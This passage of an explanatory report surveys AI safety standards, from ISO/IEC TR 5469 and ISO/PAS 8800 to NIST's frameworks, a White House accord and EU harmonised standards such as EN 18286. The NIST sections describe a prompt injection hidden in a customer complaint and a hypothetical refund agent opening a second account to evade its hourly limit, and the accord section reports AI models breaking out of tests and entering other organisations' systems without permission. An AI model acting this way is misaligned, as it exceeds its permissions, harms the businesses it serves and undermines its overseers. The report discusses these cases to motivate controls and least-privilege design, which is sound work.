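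An accuracy figure doesn't solve this, because a model could recognise 99.9% of people in the test pictures and still miss nearly everyone in a wheelchair. TR 5469 instead suggests four questions about the test data. Does the data include every dangerous situation that the hazard analysis identified? Does it cover the reasonable variations of each? Is there enough data, and is it diverse enough? Does the model give stable results when a picture changes in ways that shouldn't matter? A committee could reuse these questions for almost any product, but each product's maker would have to collect its own pictures.

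### How TR 5469 sorts uses of AI

TR 5469 gives an example scheme for deciding how far existing safety standards still apply. The first step is to identify the AI's role. The levels in this table come from the report, which India adopted word for word in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The examples apply the levels to the packaging robot.

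| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, can make decisions automatically | A model stops the robot when it sees a person |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, cannot make such decisions | A model reports that a safety sensor is getting dirty |
| B1 | Used only in development; the resulting function can make decisions automatically | An AI tool writes the code that triggers the stop |
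| B2 | Used only in development; no automatic decisions | An AI tool suggests test cases to the engineers |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A model plans the robot's path and brings it near people more often |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated from it | A model on another computer counts finished packages |

The scheme then sorts the technology into three classes. In Class I, engineers can develop and review the AI under existing functional safety standards. A simple model whose numbers an engineer chose by hand may fall in this class. In Class II, existing standards cover only part of the work, but engineers can fill the gap with extra methods, such as the checks on test data. In Class III, nobody knew of adequate methods when the report came out.

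One product can contain technology of several classes. The ordinary code that runs a neural network may be Class I, but the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III. A large language model that decided when to stop the robot would probably be Class III at level A1, and the report gives no accepted way to make this safe enough. At level D, even Class III technology is acceptable, because engineers can apply existing standards to the barrier between the AI and the safety function. Level D is also the only level that allows a model to keep learning while in use.

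This gives designers a good reason to move AI out of the safety function. The packaging robot could use any model to plan its movements, as long as a conventional scanner and brake stopped it near people. The maker could then replace the model every few months and keep most of the evidence for the scanner and brake. It would still have to check that the new model didn't make the robot approach people more often or move too fast for the brake. A scanner also protects only against hazards it can detect. One that stops a hospital robot from running into a patient can't detect that the robot is bringing the wrong medicine.

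In KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, two German workplace safety experts, André Steimers and Thomas Bömer, objected that the usage levels in a draft of the scheme do not reflect how dangerous the whole system is. A model that stops a heavy press and one that stops a small label printer could both be at level A1. Designers could partly address this by using the reliability levels of IEC 61508, which depend on the risk, alongside the usage levels of TR 5469.

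Steimers and Bömer's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the classes depend on whether existing standards fit the technology, even though the report exists because those standards hardly deal with AI. The classes therefore give little help to an engineer who doesn't know whether the standards fit. Steimers and Bömer preferred to judge AI by its own properties, such as its complexity and how well people can understand its decisions. The published report discusses these properties at length and calls them highly relevant to the classification, but its three classes still depend on how far engineers can meet safety requirements with known methods.

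### The unfinished successor, TS 22440

As a technical report, TR 5469 cannot set requirements. SC 42 and the IEC committee responsible for IEC 61508 are therefore writing a technical specification, TS 22440, in three parts: requirements, guidance and worked examples. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, the guidance covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI system, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. TR 5469 covers essentially the same three uses. The specification will also cover how security threats can affect safety, such as an attacker altering what a camera sees.

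SC 42 registered the first part as a project in May 2024. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, the comment period for the third part closed on 11 April 2026. In June all three parts were still committee drafts. They need another vote before publication, so they are unlikely to be published before 2027. SC 42's 2025 plan allowed up to three years for publication. The committee would then start work on a second edition and might turn the specification into a full international standard. The plan also provided for a joint vote with the European AI standards committee, so that Europe would not have to write a separate text.

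### Road vehicles went ahead

Car makers began addressing machine learning before TS 22440 was available. Their main functional safety standard, ISO 26262, applies the ideas of IEC 61508 to vehicles and had the same problem with machine learning. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) recommended extending the standard to cover the machine learning life cycle, with different requirements for functions that engineers can fully specify and those they cannot. It also recommended allowing machine learning only in individual components, because the usual safety techniques would not work on a system that had learned its whole task from data.

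ISO published a separate specification, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024. It covers the AI itself and is used alongside two older standards. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 deals with systems that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation, such as a camera that cannot recognise a pedestrian in fog.

Engineers first work out what the whole vehicle function must do to be safe, then assign some of those requirements to the AI. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applied this process to a model that estimates a battery's remaining charge. Such a model needs ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800, whereas a driving function that uses cameras or radar also needs ISO 21448. The process is iterative because engineers may find that the AI cannot meet a requirement and have to change the design of the surrounding system.

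*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes the next steps. Before preparing the data and developing the model, the team starts building the case that the AI will be safe enough and derives specific requirements from its hazard analysis, the range of inputs the AI will encounter, and weaknesses found in operation. The paper's example is a module that detects whether an automated car is still inside the area where it may drive itself. The same steps would work equally well for a lift or a robot, but those products would need different requirements.

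The road vehicle committee is already planning to replace this specification. In February 2026, ISO registered proposals for ISO/PAS 8800-1, on definitions and concepts, and ISO/PAS 8800-2, on general requirements. The split would leave room for further parts on particular vehicle functions, although ISO had not announced any. In the same month, other committees proposed standards for AI that analyses dental X-rays and for autonomous machines that work the soil. If these committees finish before TS 22440 is complete, each will have to settle many of the questions that TS 22440 was supposed to cover for all of them.

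## What has NIST published, and how is it adapted to a product?

NIST has published a general framework for managing the risks of AI and is writing more specific guidance for particular technologies, industries and kinds of system. The documents are free to read, and private companies don't have to follow them. They give a company a thorough list of things to do but mostly let the company decide how safe its product must be. The safety commitments that six large AI companies made at the White House in September 2026 also leave the companies to set the required level of safety.

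NIST, part of the US Commerce Department, coordinates the federal government's work on AI standards. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". NIST renamed its current projects but left older publications unchanged, according to its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. An "SI system" in a NIST document may therefore be an ordinary chatbot.

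### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST released its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) after several public drafts and workshops. It applies to any AI product in any industry and divides risk management into four functions. The table shows how they apply to the hospital triage tool.

| Function | What the organisation does | Example for the triage tool |
|---|---|---|
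| Govern | Sets policies, assigns responsibility and encourages staff to take risk seriously | A clinical adviser can block a release |
| Map | Works out where people will use the system, whom it affects and what could go wrong | The tool may underrate patients who describe their pain in unusual ways |
| Measure | Tests the system and tracks the risks | The team counts urgent patients whom the tool ranks as able to wait |
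| Manage | Decides which risks to deal with first, and acts on them | The hospital switches the tool off if that count rises |

*NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile* (2026), an online summary, counts 72 outcomes across the functions. An outcome is a situation that the organisation should bring about. One outcome under "govern" is that legal and regulatory requirements "are understood, managed, and documented", which would suit a bank as well as a toy maker. An outcome under "measure" looks stricter. The organisation should show that the system is safe and that its "residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance". Residual risk is what remains after the safeguards. But NIST does not prescribe a tolerance, so each organisation chooses its own. One hospital might let the tool underrate one urgent patient in a hundred, and another only one in ten thousand,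 yet both could achieve the outcome with the same software.

The framework overlaps a good deal with ISO/IEC 42001, although NIST does not certify companies that follow it. It is also easier for a government to change, because NIST does not need a vote of member countries. This helps the framework keep up with the technology, but it also ties the text to the priorities of the administration in office. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, for example, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. The draft keeps the four functions, so a company that has organised its records around them should not have to start again.

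### Profiles for a technology or an industry

NIST adapts the framework through profiles. The best known is the generative AI profile of July 2024. It covers twelve risks, including confabulation (confident false statements), leaks of personal data, and help with making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. NIST suggests actions for these risks and links those actions to outcomes in the general framework.

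A company that sells a customer service chatbot to online shops could use the profile as a checklist. The company would spend most of its time on confabulation, privacy and security, and very little on weapons. The profile suggests setting minimum performance thresholds for approving a release, but the company would still have to decide how many wrong answers about refunds are too many.

Bisconti and Galisai wanted profiles to supply these numbers. The generative AI profile can't easily do so because it adapts the framework to a technology that shops, hospitals and law firms all use. A profile for one industry is more likely to supply them. In April 2026, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page announced a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile, which will point operators to specific risk management practices. Even this profile may be too broad to set a single error rate, since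 critical infrastructure includes both water treatment and hospitals.

NIST has also drafted a profile of its Cybersecurity Framework for AI. It covers protecting AI systems, using AI in cyber defence and defending against attackers who use AI. The draft is voluntary, but KPMG (2026) expects that regulators might use it to judge whether a company has taken enough care over security.

### Overlays for the catalogue of security controls

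Control overlays are more specific than profiles. They start from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, which are safeguards such as access limits, logs and backups. Federal agencies must apply the catalogue to their own computer systems, but it is voluntary for private companies. Nobody needs every control, so NIST provides baselines, which are sets of controls for systems where a security failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. An overlay adjusts a baseline to a particular kind of system, and can add controls, remove them or explain how to apply them. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes the result as a "fully-specified" set of controls and guidance.

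In August 2025, NIST proposed five AI overlays, for generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and the developers of AI systems. In January 2026 it issued an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, such as a model that scores loan applications. NIST listed no draft for agents when it updated the project's page in October, so companies that use agents have to adapt the catalogue themselves.

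### Applying one control to an AI agent

For example, the control called "least privilege" limits users, and "processes acting on behalf of users", to the access they need for their assigned tasks. NIST wrote it for ordinary software, but the wording fits an AI agent well. The moderate and high baselines include this control, but the low baseline does not. An overlay could add it for every agent, even one in a low-impact system.

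Suppose the online shop's chatbot becomes an agent that can look up orders, issue refunds and send emails. The shop already applies least privilege to the clerks who do this work. It could base the agent's permissions on theirs, but it would have to change most of them. The limits here are only illustrations.

| Permission | Human clerk | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The clerk's own login | An identity of its own, separate from any employee's |
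| Reading orders | Any order in the shop | Only orders of the customer in the current conversation |
| Refunds | Up to $200 each | Up to $50 each, and at most 20 an hour |
| Email | Any address | Only the address on the order |
| Expiry | When the clerk leaves or changes jobs | When the conversation ends |

The agent gets narrower permissions partly because it is easier to misuse. A customer could hide an instruction in a complaint, such as "send me the last hundred orders", and the model might follow it. The agent also works much faster. A clerk who misunderstood the refund policy might make a dozen mistakes before a colleague noticed, but an agent could make thousands overnight. The catalogue's wording doesn't mention an hourly limit, and a company that copied its clerks' permissions might not think of one.

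The shop also has to decide where to enforce the limits. If "never refund more than $50" appears only in the model's instructions, a customer may talk the model into a larger refund. The refund software should reject any refund over $50, even if the model submits it. Engineers can then test the limits without the model by using the agent's identity to request a $51 refund or open another customer's order.

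This also makes the evidence easier to reuse. If the shop replaces the model but keeps the same tools and permissions, its tests of the refund software remain valid, much as tests of a robot's conventional scanner and brake remain valid when the robot gets new path-planning software. The shop would still have to repeat its tests of the model's judgement, because an agent that gave $50 to everyone who asked would comply with least privilege until it reached the hourly limit.

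The overlays are meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so they would be less useful for a robot. Least privilege could stop a warehouse robot from accepting a stranger's commands, but the maker would need functional safety standards to stop the robot from hitting someone while it carried out an authorised command.

### Zero drafts

NIST also tries to speed up the work of standards bodies such as ISO. In *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, Jesse Dunietz writes that NIST keeps hearing that people want some AI standards as soon as possible and want a very wide range of experts to help write them. More participants usually make a committee slower, so since March 2025 NIST has been piloting a process in which it collects comments and writes a thorough "zero draft" before any committee starts work.

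For each topic, NIST publishes an outline, asks for comments, writes a zero draft and revises it. It then submits the text to a standards body as a proposal for a new project. The standards body may reject the proposal or change the text, so a company that follows a zero draft might have to change its documents later.

NIST chose two topics for the pilot:

- **Documentation of models and datasets.** NIST released the first full draft in July 2026 and took comments until 16 September. It contains templates and lists of the fields that public documentation should or could include. The next version may be the last before NIST submits it.
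- **Testing, evaluation, verification and validation.** This was still an outline in July 2026. The draft will provide a general framework for planning tests around goals that each organisation sets. It will not focus on specific test methods.

The documentation draft could help a robot maker that buys a language model from another company. If every supplier used the same template, the maker could quickly compare what they disclose about their training data. The testing draft would help the maker plan its own tests, but it would still have to find or invent a way to measure, say, how well the robot understands quiet speech.

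It is too early to tell whether zero drafts save time. The first one took 16 months from the start of the pilot. If ISO accepted it in early 2027 and took its usual 18 to 36 months, the standard would come out between mid-2028 and early 2030.

### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that works with AI companies and tests their models, launched an initiative on AI agents on 17 February 2026. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three areas of work. CAISI would support industry-led standards and American leadership in international standards bodies, encourage open-source protocols (shared rules that let agents exchange information with other software), and advance research on agents' security and identity. The announcement is as much about adoption as safety, and NIST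 warns that companies may hesitate to use agents that are unreliable or cannot work together.

NIST began by asking for comments on agent security until 9 March and on a concept paper about agent identity until 2 April. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, reported that the security questions covered human supervision, logs of what agents do, and attacks through an agent's tools. The identity project would explore how existing standards for logins and permissions could apply to agents, which is the problem the shop faced with its refund agent. The centre also planned listening sessions in April with the finance, healthcare and education sectors.

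The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October NIST published Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), the second post in a series on how to identify agents and control their access. In November the centre issued draft practices for evaluating "uplift", roughly the extra ability people gain from using an AI system. NIST is taking comments on them until 22 February 2027.

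The guidance closest to a shared baseline is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST wrote with two US security agencies, NSA and CISA. Its ten voluntary practices cover preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents. For example, developers should verify and strengthen containment before they restart an agent that has misbehaved. The practices build on NIST's existing cybersecurity guidance and refer to specific controls in it. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

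The document also defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that break the operator's rules, controls or security measures, without direction from the operator or an attacker. If a customer tricked the refund agent into revealing a stranger's order, the shop would have an ordinary security incident. If the agent created a second account to get round its hourly limit, and nobody had told it to, that would probably be a control incident. Companies could use this distinction for very different agents, although they might disagree about which actions are "significant".

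NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists an update to the agency's general incident response guidelines among the next steps. More than 400 people attended the workshop, which was held in May 2026.

### The White House accord

While NIST was collecting comments, the largest developers made commitments directly to the president. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The two-page text, also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", followed several incidents in which AI models broke out of tests. Anthropic alone had reported four cases of its models accessing other organisations' systems without permission, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

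webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company commits to four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models do not hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
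3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the repairs.

All of this is voluntary. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories accepted that it might later make sense to turn the steps into law. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but did not name any members.

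The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have what the White House calls "minimum internal standards for internal controls" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*), and they aim to hold the first board review by the same date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

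The companies will write the standards. The accord commits them to meet regularly and develop standards and best practices together, but the word "internal" suggests that each may write its own minimum for January. These minimums could differ widely. One company might count every unapproved network connection as a failure of its controls, and another only a break-in that harmed somebody. After the same events, the first would report dozens of failures and the second none, and both auditors could confirm that the company had followed its standard. Neither the four layers nor the deadlines give NIST a role in writing the standards. The companies could still use the definition of a control incident that NIST and the security agencies published in October, which would at least let auditors compare results.

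### Can a company fail a framework without thresholds?

Because NIST's framework sets no thresholds, it is much harder for a company to fail it for selling a dangerous product than for being careless. An honest assessor could find that a company had never tested its product, or had put nobody in charge of it, and that company would clearly fall short of NIST's outcomes. But a company that tested carefully, found a high error rate and recorded its decision to accept it could achieve most of them. Critics can argue that a framework without thresholds is impossible to fail, but that overstates the problem a little.

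The usual reply is that NIST left the thresholds out on purpose. arc42's *NIST AI RMF*, a guide for software architects, notes that the framework defines a process instead of a fixed set of controls so that organisations can adapt it. This seems right for a framework that covers both toys and hospital software.

The reply is less convincing for the accord. Most of its signatories build similar models and worry about the same incidents, so they could agree on some numbers, such as how quickly a developer must be able to halt an agent that has left its test environment. This limit would need far less adapting than a single error rate for all AI products.

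Customers can also add thresholds to a voluntary framework. Pillsbury observes that NIST's frameworks often influence purchasing rules and what financial regulators expect of the firms they supervise. A hospital could require its triage supplier to follow the AI Risk Management Framework and set a contractual limit on the share of urgent patients whose urgency the tool underrates. A large hospital group probably has the staff and bargaining power to do this, but a small clinic may have to accept the supplier's limit.

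## How does the EU give shared standards legal force?

The EU can give a voluntary standard a legal effect that NIST's frameworks lack. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the Commission has checked the standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product following it meets the parts of the law it covers. For the EU's AI Act, only EN 18286 had completed this process by December 2026. It covers how a company manages quality, so a maker still has to use other means to prove most of what matters about the product.

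### From a legal duty to a cited standard

Since 1985, EU product laws have set "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards, as the European Commission explained to the European Ombudsman. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* says that the AI Act borrows this approach from product safety law, unlike the EU's earlier laws on data protection and online platforms. Other recent laws also use this method, including the Cyber Resilience Act, which still has no standard for AI agents.

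The AI Act's strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act lists emergency patient triage as high-risk, so the hospital triage tool would qualify, but the online shop's chatbot would not. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but it doesn't specify how many urgent patients a triage tool may rate as less urgent than they are.

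The Commission starts to fill such gaps by sending the standards bodies a formal request. It sent one to CEN and CENELEC in 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced it in 2025. The request covers ten areas, from risk management to cybersecurity, and requires the two bodies to report on progress every six months.

Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, then writes the drafts. Experts join through their national standards bodies. Seven Commission officials had registered as observers by February 2026. They explain the law and warn the committee about problems, but they do not draft or vote.

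The finished draft goes to a public enquiry, where anyone with an interest can comment through a national standards body. The national members then normally hold a formal vote, and if they approve the text, it becomes a European Standard. It has no special legal effect at this point.

Next, the Commission assesses the text against a checklist. The requirements should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and they should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. The tests should be reproducible. About a dozen officials tried the checklist on all the AI drafts in February 2025 and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were and how the standards fitted together.

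If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins. A member state or the European Parliament can still object that the standard falls short of the law, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. If the standards bodies deliver an inadequate standard, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", though in February 2026 it had no plans to do so.

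### What the presumption spares a maker

According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, the presumption shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to disprove conformity. The triage tool's supplier can then defend a procedure by showing that it followed the standard, without having to argue that the procedure was a good way to meet a vaguely worded article.

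Under Article 40, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, this protection applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations". EN 18286 covers Article 17, on quality management. A supplier that followed it perfectly would still have to prove that its training data suited the hospital's patients and that nurses could overrule the tool.

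A lawyer might question even the presumption for quality management, which Article 17 covers, because the European Commission's 2025 request describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, which are in a different part of the Act. The Commission doesn't seem to share this doubt, since it has judged standards against Article 17 and cited EN 18286.

A supplier that relies on the presumption must still complete a conformity assessment, write technical documentation, sign a declaration that the tool complies, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents. For triage, the Act lets the supplier carry out the assessment itself, with or without a harmonised standard. For biometric systems such as remote face recognition, the supplier can choose to do this only if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. Otherwise, it needs an outside body to assess the system.

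The presumption also does not protect a dangerous product. If nurses reported that the tool kept ranking stroke patients as able to wait, the Act would allow an authority to investigate and demand changes, even if the tool complied with every requirement.

### EN 18286, the first cited standard

Sources disagree about when EN 18286 was finished, partly because they refer to different steps.

| Date | Step |
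|---|---|
| October 2025 | JTC 21's draft for public enquiry |
| 11 June 2026 | The approval vote closes |
| 23 July 2026 | The British national edition comes out |
| 30 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC announce publication |
| 14 October 2026 | The citation in the Official Journal takes effect |

The date of the vote comes from the catalogue entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), which then listed 4 August as the expected publication date. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* also places the approval in June. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, gives 12 July as the adoption date, possibly because it counts a later formal step. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication at the end of July.

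Some reports said the standard had legal effect before it did. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) stated on 23 July that the standard provided a presumption of conformity, nearly three months before the Commission cited it. The Commission did so through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, which Digital Policy Alert lists as applying from 14 October. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es.

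The October 2025 draft defines quality as compliance with all the AI Act's requirements for providers. The company must write a compliance strategy and assign responsibilities. It decides the stages of the product's life cycle, and controls its data, its suppliers and any changes to the system. After the sale, it must monitor the product and report serious incidents. An annex describes how to consult the people affected about their fundamental rights.

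Much of this resembles ISO/IEC 42001, and the draft includes a table matching the clauses of the two standards. A medical device company could also build the new requirements into its existing quality system. The Commission nevertheless rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a way to meet Article 17, because its objective and concept of risk differ from the Act's. A company can use ISO/IEC 42001 to manage risks to its own objectives, such as losing a hospital contract, while the Act addresses risks to people, such as a patient waiting too long for care.

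The Commission's checklist fits this standard awkwardly, because it calls for requirements about the product rather than the company, and a quality management standard is almost entirely about the company. The Commission could hardly refuse to cite the standard for that reason, since the law itself requires a quality management system. As a result, the first AI standard with legal force is a process standard, much like the voluntary ones from ISO and NIST.

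### The other drafts

The remaining standards would tie the presumption of conformity more closely to the product itself. JTC 21 has divided the ten areas of the request among several documents. Applying them to the triage tool would raise questions such as these.

| Subject | Document | Question for the triage tool |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 (cited) | Who must approve a change to the model? |
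| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Which patients might the tool harm, and how badly? |
| Data quality and bias | prEN 18284 and prEN 18283 | Do the records include enough elderly patients? |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | Can a nurse see why the tool gave a low rank, and change it? |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | How does the tool perform when a blood pressure reading is missing? |
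| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Can an outsider alter the records it learns from? |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | What should an assessor check? |

The prefix "pr" marks a draft. JTC 21 also works on subjects outside this list, such as the skills of AI ethicists, which EN 18274 covers.

The risk management standard, prEN 18228, is probably the most important of these, because a company's risk assessment affects how it handles data, testing and oversight. The standard was still a working draft in October 2025, and the latest draft dates from May 2026. It supports Article 9 of the Act, which requires a provider to identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must also test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance, so it cannot choose a pass mark after seeing the results.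 But Article 9 lets the provider choose the thresholds, as long as they are appropriate to the system's purpose.

prEN 18228 also has to deal with harm to fundamental rights, which Guide 51's definition of harm doesn't clearly cover, and the draft has an annex on these rights. A risk assessment of the face recognition terminal beside the lift would therefore have to consider the tenants' privacy as well as the chance of locking them out. Engineers have long experience of grading injuries from a bruise to a death. They have much less experience of grading a loss of privacy, and two competent assessors could easily disagree about how serious it was.

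### The shortcut of October 2025 and the new deadlines

The draft standards were far behind schedule. High-risk requirements were originally due to apply in August 2026 for most listed uses, such as hiring and triage, and in August 2027 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as lifts. In October 2025, ten months before the first deadline, none of the standards was ready.

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC then agreed on two exceptional measures, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts before the working groups made final comments. If a draft then passed its public enquiry, the members would skip the formal vote and publish it. The boards aimed to have the standards available by the end of 2026.

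CEN-CENELEC defended the decision as temporary and consistent with consensus, because the working groups would still see each draft and the enquiry would remain open to everyone. This defence is partly right, since outsiders give most of their input during the enquiry and a second vote mostly adds delay when the text hardly changes.

The stronger objection is that, on the short route, a committee publishes the text and saves the comments for the next edition. On the normal route, it can correct the text after the enquiry and ask members to approve the corrected version. If a doctors' association correctly pointed out that a robustness test ignored missing data, the flawed test could still enter the published standard. The Commission might spot the problem before citing the standard, but then the short route would have saved no time. EN 18286 apparently did not take this route, since CEN's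 catalogue records a formal approval vote.

Meanwhile, the Commission proposed making the start date of the high-risk rules depend on the availability of standards and other support, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). This would have spared companies from complying without standards, but it would also have let delays in a private committee postpone people's legal protection.

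The final law set fixed dates instead. Most listed high-risk uses must comply from 2 December 2027, and AI in products that other safety laws cover must comply from 2 August 2028. The Council of the EU (2026) approved the change on 29 June, after Parliament voted on 16 June. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before the first original deadline. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites the delayed standards as one reason compliance was more burdensome than expected.

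The postponement weakens the argument CEN and CENELEC made for skipping votes when their deadline was August 2026. The standards are still somewhat urgent, because a company needs perhaps a year after reading one to change its testing and records. But taking a few extra months to correct a draft would now be much less of a problem than it would have been in 2025.

The new dates also mean EN 18286 has little practical legal effect yet. A supplier can use the standard to prepare and can show it to customers, but won't need the presumption for the triage tool until December 2027.

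### A generic standard for a specific problem

More time won't solve every problem with the drafts. *Lost in Vagueness*, a November 2025 paper, identified a conflict between the standards' need to apply to every high-risk system and their need to tell each provider concretely how to comply. The paper's example is robustness, which Article 15 of the Act requires but hardly defines.

The paper argues that what counts as robustness depends on the system's use, data and type of model, and on the environment in which people use it. To test for robustness, a provider has to decide which aspect of performance should stay stable and under which disturbances.

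For example, the triage tool should give a patient the same rank if a nurse misspells "chest pain". But it should change the rank if the nurse enters an oxygen level of 85% where the earlier reading was 97%, because the patient may be in danger. A general test that altered every input slightly and scored the tool on the stability of its answers could therefore give it a higher score for ignoring a medical emergency. To write a better test, the committee would need to know which changes matter to a patient, and that knowledge would not help it write one for a program that ranks job applications.

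According to *Lost in Vagueness*, the Commission does recognise this in its request, which allows standards to offer a range of technical options from which a provider chooses based on the system's purpose. The paper found that the planned standards, which focus on covering all sectors, did not yet give that much detail. Offering options is also in tension with the Commission's own checklist, under which standards should leave no room for arbitrary choices. The committee could reconcile the two by stating when each option is suitable, but it would need sector knowledge to do that well.

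As a remedy, *Lost in Vagueness* proposes layers of standards, similar to those Bisconti and Galisai proposed a few months later. Domain-specific standards would identify the risks at each stage of a system's life and recommend suitable practices. The paper adds a continually updated repository where providers could propose new test methods and share what they had learned. If a hospital supplier found a good way to test for missing readings, others could use it without waiting years for a new edition of the standard.

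The repository would be useful, but it could not easily carry the presumption of conformity. The Commission assesses and cites a particular edition, such as EN 18286:2026, and a collection that changed every month would no longer match the text it had checked. The paper treats the methods in the repository as informative, which avoids this problem but means that using them would not give a provider the legal protection. Somebody would also have to reject bad methods, because providers would have an interest in proposing tests that their own products pass.

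### Who writes the standards

Because these texts can have legal effects, it matters who decides what they contain. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors business lobbying, argued that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting. In July 2025 it complained to the Ombudsman that the Commission let the process stay too secret. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and open the committee's minutes and working documents to the public.

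The Commission replied with the results of a questionnaire that JTC 21 launched in March 2025, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. This is weak evidence against the complaint. The Commission admitted that it had no official statistics. The results are on an online platform that requires a login, and the platform's list of members gives the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer. "Independents" could also include consultants who work for technology companies, and the campaign group wanted to know who such consultants' clients were.

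The number of experts is also a poor measure of influence. A large company can pay several engineers to attend every drafting meeting, while a consumer group may have to choose one meeting. The EU helps the smaller organisations by giving an average of €1.37 million a year to the European consumer body ANEC and €366,000 to the trade unions' confederation for their work on standards of all kinds. The Commission acknowledges that long procedures and the cost of taking part still make their work difficult.

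These groups do have some power in JTC 21. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group that writes the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ANEC has experts in every working group, and CEN-CENELEC says these experts contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The trade unions lead a task group on making participation more inclusive.

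The Commission also defended the role of industry, arguing that companies have technical knowledge the drafts need and will be the main users of the standards. It rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, because this would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. That is a good reason to let companies take part, but not to keep their names secret, since a committee could accept an engineer from an AI company and still publish who employs them.

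Under CEN and CENELEC's own confidentiality rules, participants who use information from a meeting that is not in the official minutes may not reveal who else took part or whom those people work for. Working documents should stay within the bodies that cooperate on the standards. The two organisations replied to the Ombudsman that they had done more than usual to inform the public about the AI standards, through a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. They also pointed to the public enquiry. Outsiders can learn from these what the committee is working on, but not which company asked to weaken a sentence.

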